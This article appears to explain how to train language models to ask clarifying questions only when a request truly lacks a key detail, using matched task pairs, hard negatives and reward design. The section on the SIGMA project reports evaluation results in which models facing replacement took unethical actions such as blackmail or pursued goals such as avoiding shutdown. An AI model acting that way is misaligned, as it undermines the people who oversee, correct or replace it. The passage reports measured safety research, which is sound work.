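# Mixing fully specified and underspecified tasks to teach language models when not to ask

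## Why a model that learns to ask also needs tasks where no question is needed

People who use language models such as ChatGPT and Claude leave details out of their requests, such as a date, a name, or which of two files they mean. The model can guess the missing detail or ask the user a clarifying question to find it out. Developers can train a model to ask more often by giving it requests that each lack something. But a model trained only on such requests never encounters a case where asking is a mistake. Adding requests that need no question supplies those cases, and the make-up of the mixture affects when the model asks after training.

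The request "Email the sales report to the client" leaves out three details. The model does not have the file's location, but it can search the company's shared drive. The user named no file format, but a PDF will do for almost anyone. Only the missing client justifies a question, because the user has several clients and nothing in the conversation or the company's records shows which one the user means.

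A task is underspecified when it lacks a detail that changes the right outcome and that only the user can supply. An incomplete request can still be fully specified. For example, "Email the sales report to the client, Northwind" doesn't give the report's location or format, but the model can complete the task as the user wants by using the request, its context and what it can look up.

### What each mistake costs

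If a model guesses which client the user means and gets it wrong, it sends the sales figures to the wrong company, and no one can unsend the email. Many wrong guesses do less harm, such as a draft in the wrong tone that the user throws away, but the user still loses time because the work has to start again.

A needless question takes perhaps ten seconds of the user's attention, and it can recur on every task. It also stops the work. Someone who asks for an email to be written and goes to lunch may come back to find a question about file formats and nothing written. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, adds a less obvious problem. Users who must confirm trivial actions may start confirming everything automatically, and then even the useful questions no longer protect them.

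| | Underspecified task (client missing) | Fully specified task (client named) |
|---|---|---|
| **Model asks** | Useful question | Needless question |
| **Model proceeds** | Guess, possibly to the wrong client | Report sent as the user wanted |

Two rates summarize the table. The needed-ask rate, the fraction of underspecified tasks on which the model asks, should be near 100%. The false-ask rate, the fraction of fully specified tasks on which the model asks, should be near zero.

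The needed-ask rate and the false-ask rate have to be read together, because a model that asks before every task has a perfect needed-ask rate and a model that never asks has a perfect false-ask rate. One can think of a model between these extremes as estimating how likely it is that a question is needed, and asking when the estimate passes a cutoff, the ask threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model ask more often when the user hasn't named a client, but also when the user has. A developer can therefore reduce wrong guesses by accepting more needless questions, but to improve both rates at once, the model has to get better at telling the two cases apart.

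The harm from needless questions also depends on the base rate, the fraction of real-world requests that need a question. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests need one, and a model asks a question on 90% of those and 20% of the rest. It asks 45 useful questions and 190 needless ones, so about four in five of its questions waste the user's time.

### What AI companies tell their models to do

AI companies publish some of their views on this trade-off, and those views differ. OpenAI tells its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, to fill gaps from context or trusted sources first, and to ask the user only if doubt remains. Instead of asking a trivial question, the model can state an assumption that the user can correct. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have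 meant another Rochester. When a wrong assumption would do lasting damage, the model should ask first. One of OpenAI's examples, a text meant for the user's spouse that goes to an ex, is close to the sales report case. OpenAI has since revised the document. The changes listed for August 18, 2026, in its *Model Release Notes* include new guidance on teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do, along with unspecified small edits. The notes list no change to the advice on asking.

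Anthropic leans further toward answering first. Its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which apply in the company's chat apps, instruct Claude to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. Answering first might fail one of OpenAI's own test cases, a request to help write a Valentine's card to a husband. OpenAI classes a generic card as a violation and prefers questions about tone and shared memories.

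Some customers want fewer questions than they get. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than its predecessors to ask when the answer could materially change the result, and this can make it stop where the user expected it to make reasonable assumptions and continue. OpenAI offers prompts that reduce this tendency, including one that tells the model to finish the work it already has authority to do before asking anything. With the sales report, the model would find the file, convert it and draft the email, then ask who should receive it.

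A developer has to settle this policy before labelling any training tasks, because the Valentine's card task is underspecified under OpenAI's rules but arguably not under Anthropic's.

### Models that notice ambiguity and answer anyway

Astra's habit is fairly new. Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models in *Knowing but Not Showing* and found that, without special training or prompting, the models hardly asked at all. They drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions typed into Google, with the possible readings recorded by annotators. The sample had 575 ambiguous questions and 425 unambiguous ones. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because the answer differs for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

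The models were tested on these questions in two settings. In one, the model had to answer, and a second model (gpt-5-nano) judged whether the response contained a clarifying question. In the other, the prompt explained what makes a question ambiguous, and the model had to label each question as ambiguous or unambiguous. The table shows results for six of the ten models without retrieved text. "Clear" questions are those the annotators considered unambiguous.

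| Model | Labelled ambiguous questions "ambiguous" | Labelled clear questions "ambiguous" | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
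| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The ten models asked for clarification on 0.2% to 4.9% of ambiguous questions, although nine of them labelled more than half of those questions ambiguous. When given relevant Wikipedia passages, the models asked even less often, on at most 2.4% of the ambiguous questions.

The results on clear questions show that the models recognize ambiguity less well than their results on ambiguous questions suggest. GPT-4o labelled four-fifths of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also more than three-fifths of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B labelled both kinds at nearly the same rate, and GPT-4 labelled few of either. The models differ much more in how readily they call a question ambiguous than in how well they separate the two kinds. Even GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which separated them best of the ten models, labelled ambiguous questions as ambiguous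 only about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. The models also asked few clarifying questions, and often asked them about questions that were already clear. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B asked slightly more often when the original question was clear than when it was ambiguous.

There are reasons not to lean too hard on the asking rates. Su and Cardie prompted the models to answer directly, which discourages questions. A factual question with three readings also often allows a reply that covers all three, whereas nobody wants the sales report sent to every client to be safe. And the models are old by now. (The two Claude models carry the version number 3.5 in most of the paper and 4.5 in one table, so their exact identity is uncertain.)

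Su and Cardie attribute the pattern to training, in which human annotators rate responses for how helpful they look and a model learns to produce what they rate highly. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) had already offered much the same explanation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. An annotator who compares single replies sees a complete answer that presumes what the user meant beside a question that has not yet produced an answer, and prefers the complete answer. Neither team isolated that cause in an experiment, but the explanation suggests letting the conversation continue and scoring how it ends.

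### How developers train a model to ask

The simplest approach is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. For the request that doesn't name a client, the example response might be "Which client should I send it to?" This training doesn't measure whether the question helped.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the result a number, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. An episode is one run through a task, from the user's request to the model's final answer or action, including any questions and replies. The reward can come at the end of the episode, so training can reinforce a question when a correct email follows it.

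GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes a group of attempts at each task. Attempts that earn more than the group's average reward become more likely, and those that earn less become less likely. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the group has no effect on the model.

Someone also has to answer the model's questions during training, and people are too slow and expensive to do so for many thousands of episodes. A user simulator, which is a language model that knows the complete task, replies as the user instead. Zhang and colleagues gave their simulator the original query, the clarifying question and the answer that a particular user expected, and had it write that user's reply. For their evaluations, they used GPT-4 as the simulator and told it to abstain if the question did not address the ambiguity. They also discarded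 replies that contained the expected answer, so that the simulator could not simply give it to the model.

### What a model can learn when every task lacks something

Suppose a developer trains a model with GRPO on many versions of the sales-report request, all with the client missing. An attempt earns 1 if the report reaches the right client and 0 otherwise. In a group of eight attempts, the model asks the simulator for the client's name in three and succeeds, and guesses in the other five and fails. The average reward is 0.375, so the three attempts with a question are 0.625 above average and the five guesses are 0.375 below. Training therefore makes asking more likely. After enough rounds, the model asks in all eight attempts, each earns 1, and the reward differences that drove the training disappear.

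The developer now has a model that asks questions, but no evidence of what prompts it to ask. It may have learned to ask when the request leaves out the client, but it could equally have learned to ask whenever someone wants an email sent, or to start every task with a question. All three habits earn the same reward on every episode in the training set.

Charging for questions does not solve this by itself. Let each question cost 0.1, and suppose for simplicity that guesses always fail:

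| Model's habit | Reward, client missing | Reward, client named |
|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Asks only if the client is missing | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Never asks | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If every training task leaves out the client, a model that always asks earns the same reward as one that asks only when it needs to, 0.9 with the penalty for asking and 1.0 without it. Tasks that name the client separate the two, but only if there is a penalty. Without one, both would earn 1.0 on those tasks too, and reinforcement learning would again have no difference in reward to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't need the penalty, because an example response to a fully specified task shows the model proceeding. How large the penalty should be depends on the ratio of the two kinds of task.

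A model trained only on underspecified tasks won't necessarily ask a question every time. A capable model starts with some sense of when a question would be odd, and part of that sense may survive training, although nothing in the training protects it.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, with 7 to 8 billion parameters) on examples in which the target response was always a clarifying question. The models then asked a question in response to all 1,960 test questions, including the 788 that were unambiguous. This is unsurprising, because they were base models with no earlier training as assistants, and asking was the only kind of reply they had been trained to give. When the researchers added examples of direct answers, the models asked on only 12% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the model.

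Their scores also show why a model might learn to always ask when questions carry no penalty. On unambiguous questions, the best Llama 2 system that always asked scored 38.3 out of 100 for answer accuracy, while the best one that could choose between asking and answering scored 28.9. So asking helped even where nothing was ambiguous, perhaps because the simulator had seen the expected answer and its replies narrowed down the possible answers. Only the count of conversational turns reflected the burden on the user. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a rule to a further round of training for the systems that could choose. This round used pairs of better and worse responses, and the rule ranked a direct answer above a question when both did equally well.

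Even so, the resulting Llama 2 system was not good at choosing when to ask. It asked on 56% of the test questions, and its choices matched the human labels of ambiguous or unambiguous 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random choices at the same overall rate. Those figures imply a needed-ask rate of about 58% and a false-ask rate of about 53%. The supervised part of the mixture may be part of the reason. Its clarifying questions and direct answers came from the same set of queries, so the same request could appear once with a question as the target and again with an answer, and the model could not tell from the wording which response to give.

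## Building pairs of the same task with and without a key detail

A matched pair is two versions of one task that differ only in whether a key detail is present. Both the request and the target response change between versions, unlike in Zhang, Knox and Choi's mixture, where queries are repeated.

### Making a pair from one complete task

The developer starts with a task that has nothing missing, such as "Find the sales report on the shared drive, turn it into a PDF and email it to the client, Northwind." The developer then lists the details and works out what would happen if the user left each one out. Here the model can find the report and choose the PDF format without help, so the client's name is the only detail worth withholding.

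The developer can test these judgments. Swapping Northwind for another client changes the right outcome, so the name matters. To find out whether only the user can supply it, the developer removes the name from the request and has a capable model attempt the task several times with the same files and tools. If the model keeps finding Northwind in old emails, the request is still fully specified. The developer then has to delete those emails from both versions of the task or withhold a different detail.

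Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, automated these steps for math problems. They picked out the sentences that contained numbers, removed one, and checked that nobody could solve the problem without it. They also kept the removed sentence, which the training environment supplied once the model reported that information was missing. In the sales-report task, the user simulator keeps the name "Northwind" for the same purpose.

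Deletion often leaves a clumsy sentence, so a person or another language model has to rewrite the request as a user might have typed it. The rewrite must not bring the client's name back or lose anything else that matters. The finished pair looks like this:

| | Client withheld | Client present |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Email the sales report to the client" | "Email the sales report to the client, Northwind" |
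| Files and records | Identical | Identical |
| Right behavior | Ask which client, then send the report to Northwind | Send the report to Northwind without asking |

Both versions have the same intended outcome, so one grader can check where the report went in each. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI agents, likewise uses the same intended outcome for one full version of each task and six underspecified ones.

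A developer with a log of real requests can instead start with an incomplete request and add the missing detail. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) took incomplete questions and had GPT-5.1, with web search, rewrite each as one that a reader could answer without further context. The prompt told the model to preserve the question's intent, scope and tone and to avoid vague references such as "this" or "here". With this method, the incomplete version is exactly what a person wrote. But the rewriting model may guess the missing detail wrongly, and then a model trained on the pair will learn the wrong outcome.

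Researchers have used pairs like these to study clarifying questions since at least 2022. In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) made 200 pairs from the trivia collection TriviaQA by replacing a name with a pronoun or making a noun phrase more general. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" One piece of information was enough to resolve each ambiguous question. They used the pairs to test whether prompts could get GPT-3 models to ask when necessary, and gave the clear version to a user simulator. They didn't train a model on the pairs. To discourage needless questions, they multiplied the score for a correct answer by 0.8, a number they called arbitrary, if the model had asked about a clear question.

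### What a pair holds constant

Suppose a developer collects 100 email tasks and 100 spreadsheet tasks from different places, and 90 of the email tasks but only 10 of the spreadsheet tasks lack a key detail. A model that asks about every email and never about a spreadsheet will be right 90% of the time, without having learned anything about missing details. If every task appears both with and without its detail, the same habit is right half the time. The model also can't do better than half by relying on anything else the two versions share, such as the task's difficulty, the user's tone or the attached files.

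A very simple model shows why. Let it estimate the probability *p* of asking from features of the request, with one adjustable weight per feature. In ordinary logistic training, each example moves the weights of the features it contains by an amount proportional to *y* − *p*, where *y* is 1 if the model should ask and 0 if it should proceed. Both versions of the sales-report task contain the feature "involves an email". Together they move its weight in proportion to

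(1 − *p*₁) + (0 − *p*₂) = 1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂,

where *p*₁ is the model's probability of asking when the client is missing and *p*₂ its probability when the client is present. Once the two probabilities add up to 1, the movements cancel. The feature "no client named" occurs only in the underspecified version, so its weight moves by 1 − *p*₁ and keeps growing until the model is certain to ask. A language model has billions of weights and no such tidy features, but shared features still pull in opposite directions across the pair.

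A twin can also help researchers find out what a training task teaches. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained the model Qwen3-4B on a single arithmetic problem about the price of a phone call, with the initial rate missing. The model learned to imitate a copy of itself that had an extra instruction to abstain when a question was unanswerable. It was then tested on 744 problems, where the correct response to an unanswerable problem was to say so. After ten updates, its accuracy rose from 66.9% to 86.6%. When Li and Gu restored the rate in the training problem and repeated the procedure, accuracy was 66.1%. The gain therefore came from the missing rate, not from extra arithmetic practice. The model never trained on both versions together, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding the twin would have helped.

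### Clues that give the answer away

Editing a task can introduce differences besides the missing detail, and a model can learn those instead. In *CLAM*, replacing "Dame Judi Dench" with "she" also shortens the question, so a model could learn to ask based on length. It could also learn to ask whenever it sees a pronoun, even in a conversation that has already named the actress. Another edit turned "Which country is Europe's largest silk producer?" into "Which country is Europe's largest producer?", which hardly anyone would type.

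To check for a length clue, a developer can train a small classifier to predict from word count alone whether a request needs a question. If length gives no clue, the classifier should be right about half the time on pairs held out of training. With 1,000 requests, chance can shift the result by about three percentage points either way. A stricter check is to count how often the underspecified version in a pair is the shorter one. That figure can be close to 100% while the classifier stays near 50%, because requests vary in length by much more than one name. Removing a harmless detail from some of the complete versions lowers the figure. For example, "Email the sales report to Northwind" is complete but shorter than "Email the sales report to the client as a PDF", which needs a question because it doesn't name the client.

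In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran checks of this kind on a related problem, predicting whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Some of their classifiers received only the question, and others only word counts. They found that text shortcuts in RepLiQA, one of their two datasets, limited what good scores on it could show about understanding.

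Their main experiment suggests how much a crude edit can hurt performance. They trained small classifiers on a language model's internal activations, using unanswerable questions either with an unhelpful passage or with the passage deleted. At test time, every question came with a passage. The table gives the chance that a classifier rated a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one on the SQuAD 2.0 dataset. Guessing would give 50%.

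| Language model | Passage kept in training | Passage deleted in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 93.4% | 90.4% |

Deleting the passage changed both the content and the length, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues could not tell which change caused the damage.

Awkward phrasing is harder to measure than length. People or another model can try to guess from a single request whether it has been edited. If they guess well, the developer can pass both versions through the same rewriting model so that they share its style. A classifier that reads the whole text is a poor check unless the developer first replaces "the client" and "the client, Northwind" with the same placeholder. Otherwise it can tell the versions apart by the name, which is the difference the trained model is supposed to detect. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their method of deleting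 sentences may have left its own traces.

*ODUTQA-MDC* (2026) made underspecified questions about tables by replacing column names with loose phrases, so that "green coverage ratio" became "how is the environment?" It then had a language model paraphrase the questions, with a ban on using the original column names. The ban stops the paraphrase from restoring the detail, but it also risks teaching a model that loose phrasing always calls for a question. To counter this, a developer can count how often each phrase occurs on each side of the pairs, then write fully specified tasks using the phrases that appear mostly in the underspecified versions. For example, "Send the report to the usual client" needs no question if the company has sent it to Northwind every month.

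The instructions around a task can also reveal its label. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes a training set that combined ordinary math problems with unanswerable ones from SUM, a collection of edited math problems. The model that wrote the example responses to the unanswerable problems was given rewritten prompts, but in training both kinds of problem had the same prompt, with no hint that declining was allowed. A developer can check for such clues by removing the user's request from both versions of a matched pair and comparing the remaining text, which should be identical.

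The last leak affects the test, not the training. If "Email the sales report to the client, Northwind" is in the training set and the version without the client's name is in the test set, the model may remember Northwind and send the report there without asking. The test would then make the model look worse at asking than it is, or better at guessing. Splitting the data by source task prevents this by keeping all versions of a task on the same side. Li and Gu split their problems this way. Searching for near-duplicates across the split will catch source tasks copied under another name.

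### How pairs enter training

In supervised fine-tuning, each pair supplies two examples, one in which the model asks and one in which it proceeds.

Preference training takes two responses to the same request and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. A matched pair of requests can use the same two responses with the ranking reversed. When the request doesn't name a client, asking ranks above sending the report to Northwind, even though Northwind is the right guess. When the request names Northwind, sending the report ranks above asking. A model that always favors questions, or always favors short replies, can't match both rankings.

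In reinforcement learning, the model attempts both versions and a grader scores each attempt. Qiu and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems in equal numbers and penalized the model for reporting a gap in a complete problem. On a test with the same mix, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct detected 41.9% of the incomplete problems before training and 86.1% after. The share of its reports that were correct rose slightly, from 95.1% to 96.1%. These figures imply that it wrongly reported a gap in about 3.5% of complete problems after training, up from about 2.2%.

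The grader has to confirm that the model actually asked. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) describe a patient who asks how often to go for checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The grading criteria required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the language model acting as judge gave it credit for asking. When Fan and Yoon deleted the content a criterion required from responses that had earned credit, GPT-4o-mini still awarded the credit 82.0% of the time. They also train on pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, and score each response only against the criteria for its own prompt.

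Developers also have to decide whether to put the two versions in the same batch, the set of episodes used for a single update to the model. If the order is random, the average update is the same either way. But the two versions pull shared features in opposite directions, and sharing a batch lets those pulls cancel within each update instead of over many updates. This reduces noise and takes almost no extra work. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), a study of unlearning, or training a model to forget certain facts, offers some support. It linked each question to forget with a similar question to retain, and all the methods did significantly worse when the researchers broke those links. This evidence is only suggestive, because forgetting is a different skill from asking.

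GRPO doesn't compare the two versions of a task just because they share a batch, since each prompt has its own group, as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out. Developers usually want this separation when teaching a model when to ask. Suppose asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1, and the model already behaves perfectly, getting 0.9 on every attempt when the prompt omits the client and 1.0 when it names the client. In separate groups, all rewards are equal, so training changes nothing. In one combined group, the average is 0.95, so every correct question scores below average and training makes it less likely.

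A developer who wants to compare the two versions can build the comparison into the reward. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026) describes a method for spatial reasoning that scores each answer to one prompt by checking whether it has the expected relation to each answer to the partner prompt. If this method were adapted to the sales-report task, an attempt that asks when the client is missing would earn the fraction of partner attempts that proceed when the client is named. An attempt that proceeds when the client is named would earn the fraction of partner attempts that ask when the client is missing. A model that always asks would earn nothing, even if questions carried no penalty. The drawback is that each reward depends on the model's behavior in another episode, which adds noise while that behavior is still erratic.

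### The pairs in SIGMA

The largest recent example of generated pairs comes from safety training. In *SIGMA*, a project from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B write and judge 7,137 pairs of dilemmas, then trained it on them. The dilemmas in each pair differ in one fact that changes what the model should do. The pairs are about permission and safety, not missing details, although the cautious response is sometimes to verify something or seek authorization.

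In one pair, an AI research assistant manages data from an ecology project, and the project lead approves an analysis that uses an old dataset. In the first version, the lead lets the assistant keep the old data for future queries. In the second, the approval covers only that analysis, not storing the data afterward. The assistant should do the analysis in both versions but keep the data only in the first. An assistant that deletes the data "to be safe" in the first version fails, much as it would by asking a needless question.

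To make a pair, the model starts from a short scenario and a section of a written specification of good behavior. It writes both prompts, a list of pass-or-fail criteria for each, one good response and some bad ones. The same model then runs three checks:

- The good response must meet all the criteria, and each bad response must fail the ones it was written to fail.
- The criteria and the good response must agree with the specification.
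- The model attempts both prompts, and at least one attempt must fail, which removes pairs that are too easy.

The model revises a rejected pair until the pair passes or the attempts run out. The instructions require that the two versions can't be told apart by surface features alone, but none of the checks test for this. In the ecology pair, the second version contains the ungrammatical phrase "this is a one-time analysis and not authorizing ongoing data retention", a small clue that a style check might catch.

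In a test where the model faces replacement, supervised fine-tuning on the pairs reduced how often it took unethical actions such as blackmail from 79.1% of runs to 3.8%. Its score on AgentHarm, which measures how far a model carries out harmful requests, fell from 22.6 to 14.8. Its score on harmless tasks that need the same tools barely changed (76.7 against 76.6), so the extra caution did not spread to harmless requests. The checks on the pairs seem to have helped. In reinforcement learning, the rate of unethical actions was 20.3% with pairs taken from before any feedback or revision, compared with 9.0% with the finished pairs.

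Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues also trained the model on 14,976 unpaired prompts, close to the 14,274 prompts in the pairs. Most of their comparisons also change the reward or the training method, but two reinforcement learning runs used the same reward, based only on the specification. The table compares these two runs with the full method, which also rewards meeting the criteria written for each prompt. The power-seeking column gives the share of scenarios in which the model pursued goals such as avoiding shutdown.

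| Reinforcement learning run | Harmful tasks (lower is better) | Harmless tasks (higher is better) | Unethical actions | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.6 | 76.6 | 79.1% | 56.6% |
| Unpaired prompts, specification reward | 16.4 | 74.8 | 25.1% | 36.8% |
| Paired prompts, specification reward | 26.7 | 78.1 | 16.0% | 43.4% |
| Paired prompts, both rewards | 14.9 | 76.9 | 9.0% | 28.9% |

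With the same reward, the paired prompts led to fewer unethical actions but also more compliance with harmful requests than before training. The two sets of prompts also differ in more than pairing, because the model wrote the unpaired ones directly from a list of subjects and threats, without the specification or the rounds of checking. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of pairing, but it gives no sign that pairs are better on every measure. Much of *SIGMA*'s success evidently depends on having specific criteria for each prompt.

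### Pairs against the same number of unrelated tasks

No published experiment appears to compare a model that learned to ask from matched pairs with one that learned from the same number of unrelated clear and unclear tasks. The nearest evidence comes from other problems and is mixed.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found an advantage for pairs without training a model at all. They recorded the internal activations of Qwen3-4B on ambiguous and clear questions and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the difference to the model's activations made it decline to answer more often, and subtracting it made the model decline less often. The effect was consistently stronger when the difference came from 64 matched pairs than when it came from ambiguous and clear questions with separate origins. The same held for questions about fictional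 things and for harmful requests. One reason for caution is that the test questions were also matched pairs, made in the same way, which may have favored the paired method. (One of the pairs they use as an illustration has a flaw of its own. It asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, and the clear version calls it "the 2006 film", which gives away the answer.)

An older result is less favorable to pairs. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) concerns models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding edited copies of existing examples made the models generalize better, but adding a similar number of ordinary new examples helped just as much. The edited copies also sometimes made models less robust on difficult test cases. The improvement over the original examples was associated with a greater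 variety of phrases in the data, and pairs provide less variety than unrelated tasks. A training set of 10,000 tasks covers only 5,000 different situations if the tasks come in pairs, compared with 10,000 if they are unrelated. A developer who uses pairs to stop the model from relying on topic or style therefore still has reason to fill part of the training set with unrelated tasks.

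## Choosing tasks that look incomplete but need no question

Matched pairs can also teach a shortcut. If the client's name is always either in the request or nowhere, a model can learn to ask whenever the request doesn't name a client. It would then ask unnecessarily when the user had named the client two messages earlier. A training set therefore also needs hard negatives, which are tasks that look underspecified but need no question.

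Other fully specified tasks, such as "Email the sales report to the client, Northwind", are easy negatives because nothing in them looks missing. Models need some of these as well. Of the 609 questions agents asked in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for users with different habits, 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, 24% concerned one the user had left out, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Some users had asked to review actions first, so part of the 53% may be confirmations they wanted. But a model soon learns to proceed on easy negatives, and then learns little more from them about when a gap in a request matters.

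### Four kinds of hard negative

| What removes the need to ask | Example | Right behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | "Email the sales report to the client", after a discussion of tomorrow's meeting with Northwind | Send it to Northwind |
| A lookup | The same request, when the report's cover page names Northwind | Open the report, then send it to Northwind |
| A safe default | "Email the sales report to Northwind", with no file format | Send a PDF |
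| An answer that covers every option | "Which client bought the most?", when the user has several clients | Compare all the clients |

The examples in which earlier conversation or a lookup supplies the missing detail use the same words as the underspecified request, so the model has to read the context to respond correctly. A developer can add them to a matched pair as extra versions. It also helps to include a version in which the user has discussed two clients and could mean either. Otherwise the model may learn that any earlier mention of a client shows which one the user means.

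Lookup tasks need the same balance. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, separates missing details that an agent can infer from the user's history from those that only the user can supply. The best agent asked for only 44.3% of the latter, and training on many successful lookups could lower that figure further. The prompt for the question-asking model in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) forbids questions about data that tools can retrieve. Training can teach the same rule, but only if the tools work in the training environment, because a failed search leaves the task underspecified.

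Some defaults are safer than others. *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing details from long tasks, scores each removed detail on its criticality to the outcome and its guessability. An agent that doesn't ask makes an error only if the criticality is at least 0.5 and the guessability is at most 0.5. Details with low criticality therefore work well in safe-default tasks.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, used a calculation instead of ratings. They wrote 43 planning tasks and hid some facts from the planning model. In one task, which involves door-to-door rides, vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. The deadline for vehicle 1 changes the best plan. The deadline for vehicle 2 sounds just as important, but the same plan is best with or without it. For each hidden fact, optimization software computed the regret

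Δ = min over plans *x* of max(ℓ₀(*x*), ℓ₁(*x*)),

where ℓ₀(*x*) is the loss from plan *x* if the fact doesn't hold and ℓ₁(*x*) is the loss if it does. The loss is 0 for the best plan and 1 for a plan that no one can carry out. The regret is the loss that a planner still risks with the safest plan it can choose without asking. If it is zero, one plan is best either way, and a question about that fact is needless.

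A fact can matter a great deal to the user and still have zero regret. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged. The regret also depends on what other information the planner has. A 25-minute limit on rides makes no difference to a planner that has only the records, but has a regret of 0.141 for one that has all the other hidden facts. A developer who edits one part of a task should therefore recheck which missing details need a question.

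Current models are poor at this distinction. The models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32% to 41% of the similar facts that didn't. This difference disappeared on the large tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per large task but learned only 37% of the facts that changed the plan.

The last kind of hard negative depends on how the developer wants the model to handle a request with several readings. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained models to list the possible interpretations of a request with an answer to each, instead of asking. They rewarded the models for covering the valid answers to ambiguous requests and for leaving out spurious alternatives on clear ones. Under this policy, many ambiguous factual questions become hard negatives, but a task like sending an email still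 needs one answer.

### Hard negatives from failed attempts at ambiguity

The hard negatives in IBM's ClariEdge dataset came from a language model that often failed to write ambiguous questions. He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, built the dataset for chat assistants that answer from retrieved documents. They gave Mistral-Large-3 existing conversations and told it to end each one with an ambiguous question about a type of thing that had several examples in the conversation. They used a basic version of this procedure on 793 conversations. For 228 longer ones, the model also reasoned step by step and checked its own work.

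The researchers then read every question. After a conversation about several Dadaist artists, "Did he have a significant impact on the movement?" is ambiguous, so they kept it labeled that way. After an explanation of bots, "their" in "What are their capabilities?" can only refer to the bots, so that question became a hard negative. They also found questions about every option at once, such as "Which one has the best battery life?" or just "Price?"

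Most of the easy clear questions came from a random sample of existing conversations. People wrote more ambiguous questions after they were given a category, such as parks. Their questions could refer to any member of the category, such as "What are the park's opening hours?" A program attached these questions to existing conversations, about a quarter of which were on a different topic.

| Kind of question | Training examples | Test examples |
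|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 967 | 104 |
| Easy clear | 1,800 | 200 |
| Hard clear | 742 | 79 |

This method needs human review, but reviewers disagree on some hard negatives. Two of the researchers independently labelled 80 test questions and differed on four, all of them among the sample's 20 hard negatives. A model that matches the dataset's labels on nearly all the hard negatives has probably learned some of the labellers' conventions as well as how to recognize when no question is needed.

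### Prompted models and fine-tuned ones

He and colleagues fine-tuned small models on this data and compared them with larger models that had only a prompt. Their accuracy figures translate into these ask rates:

| Model | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about easy clear questions | Asked about hard clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 93.3% | 27.5% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 48.1% | 9.5% | 7.6% |
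| Granite-4.1-3B, prompted | 26.9% | 12.0% | 44.3% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, fine-tuned | 91.3% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| Granite-4.0-micro, fine-tuned | 84.6% | 1.5% | 12.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol asked too often and GPT-4o too rarely, but both asked more often about ambiguous questions than about hard negatives, by 41 and 40 percentage points respectively. On these questions, the two models therefore differ mainly in how readily they ask. The prompted Granite-4.1-3B did worse than either, asking about hard negatives more often than about ambiguous questions, as if it were reacting to words like "this" and "their". After fine-tuning, it almost matched GPT-5.6 Sol on ambiguous questions and rarely asked for clarification it didn't need.

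The comparison somewhat favors the fine-tuned models. The prompt told models to ask unless the question had a clear interpretation, but didn't explain that "Which one has the best battery life?" calls for a comparison of all the options. The fine-tuned models were trained on hundreds of labelled examples of such conventions, so a fuller prompt might have narrowed the gap.

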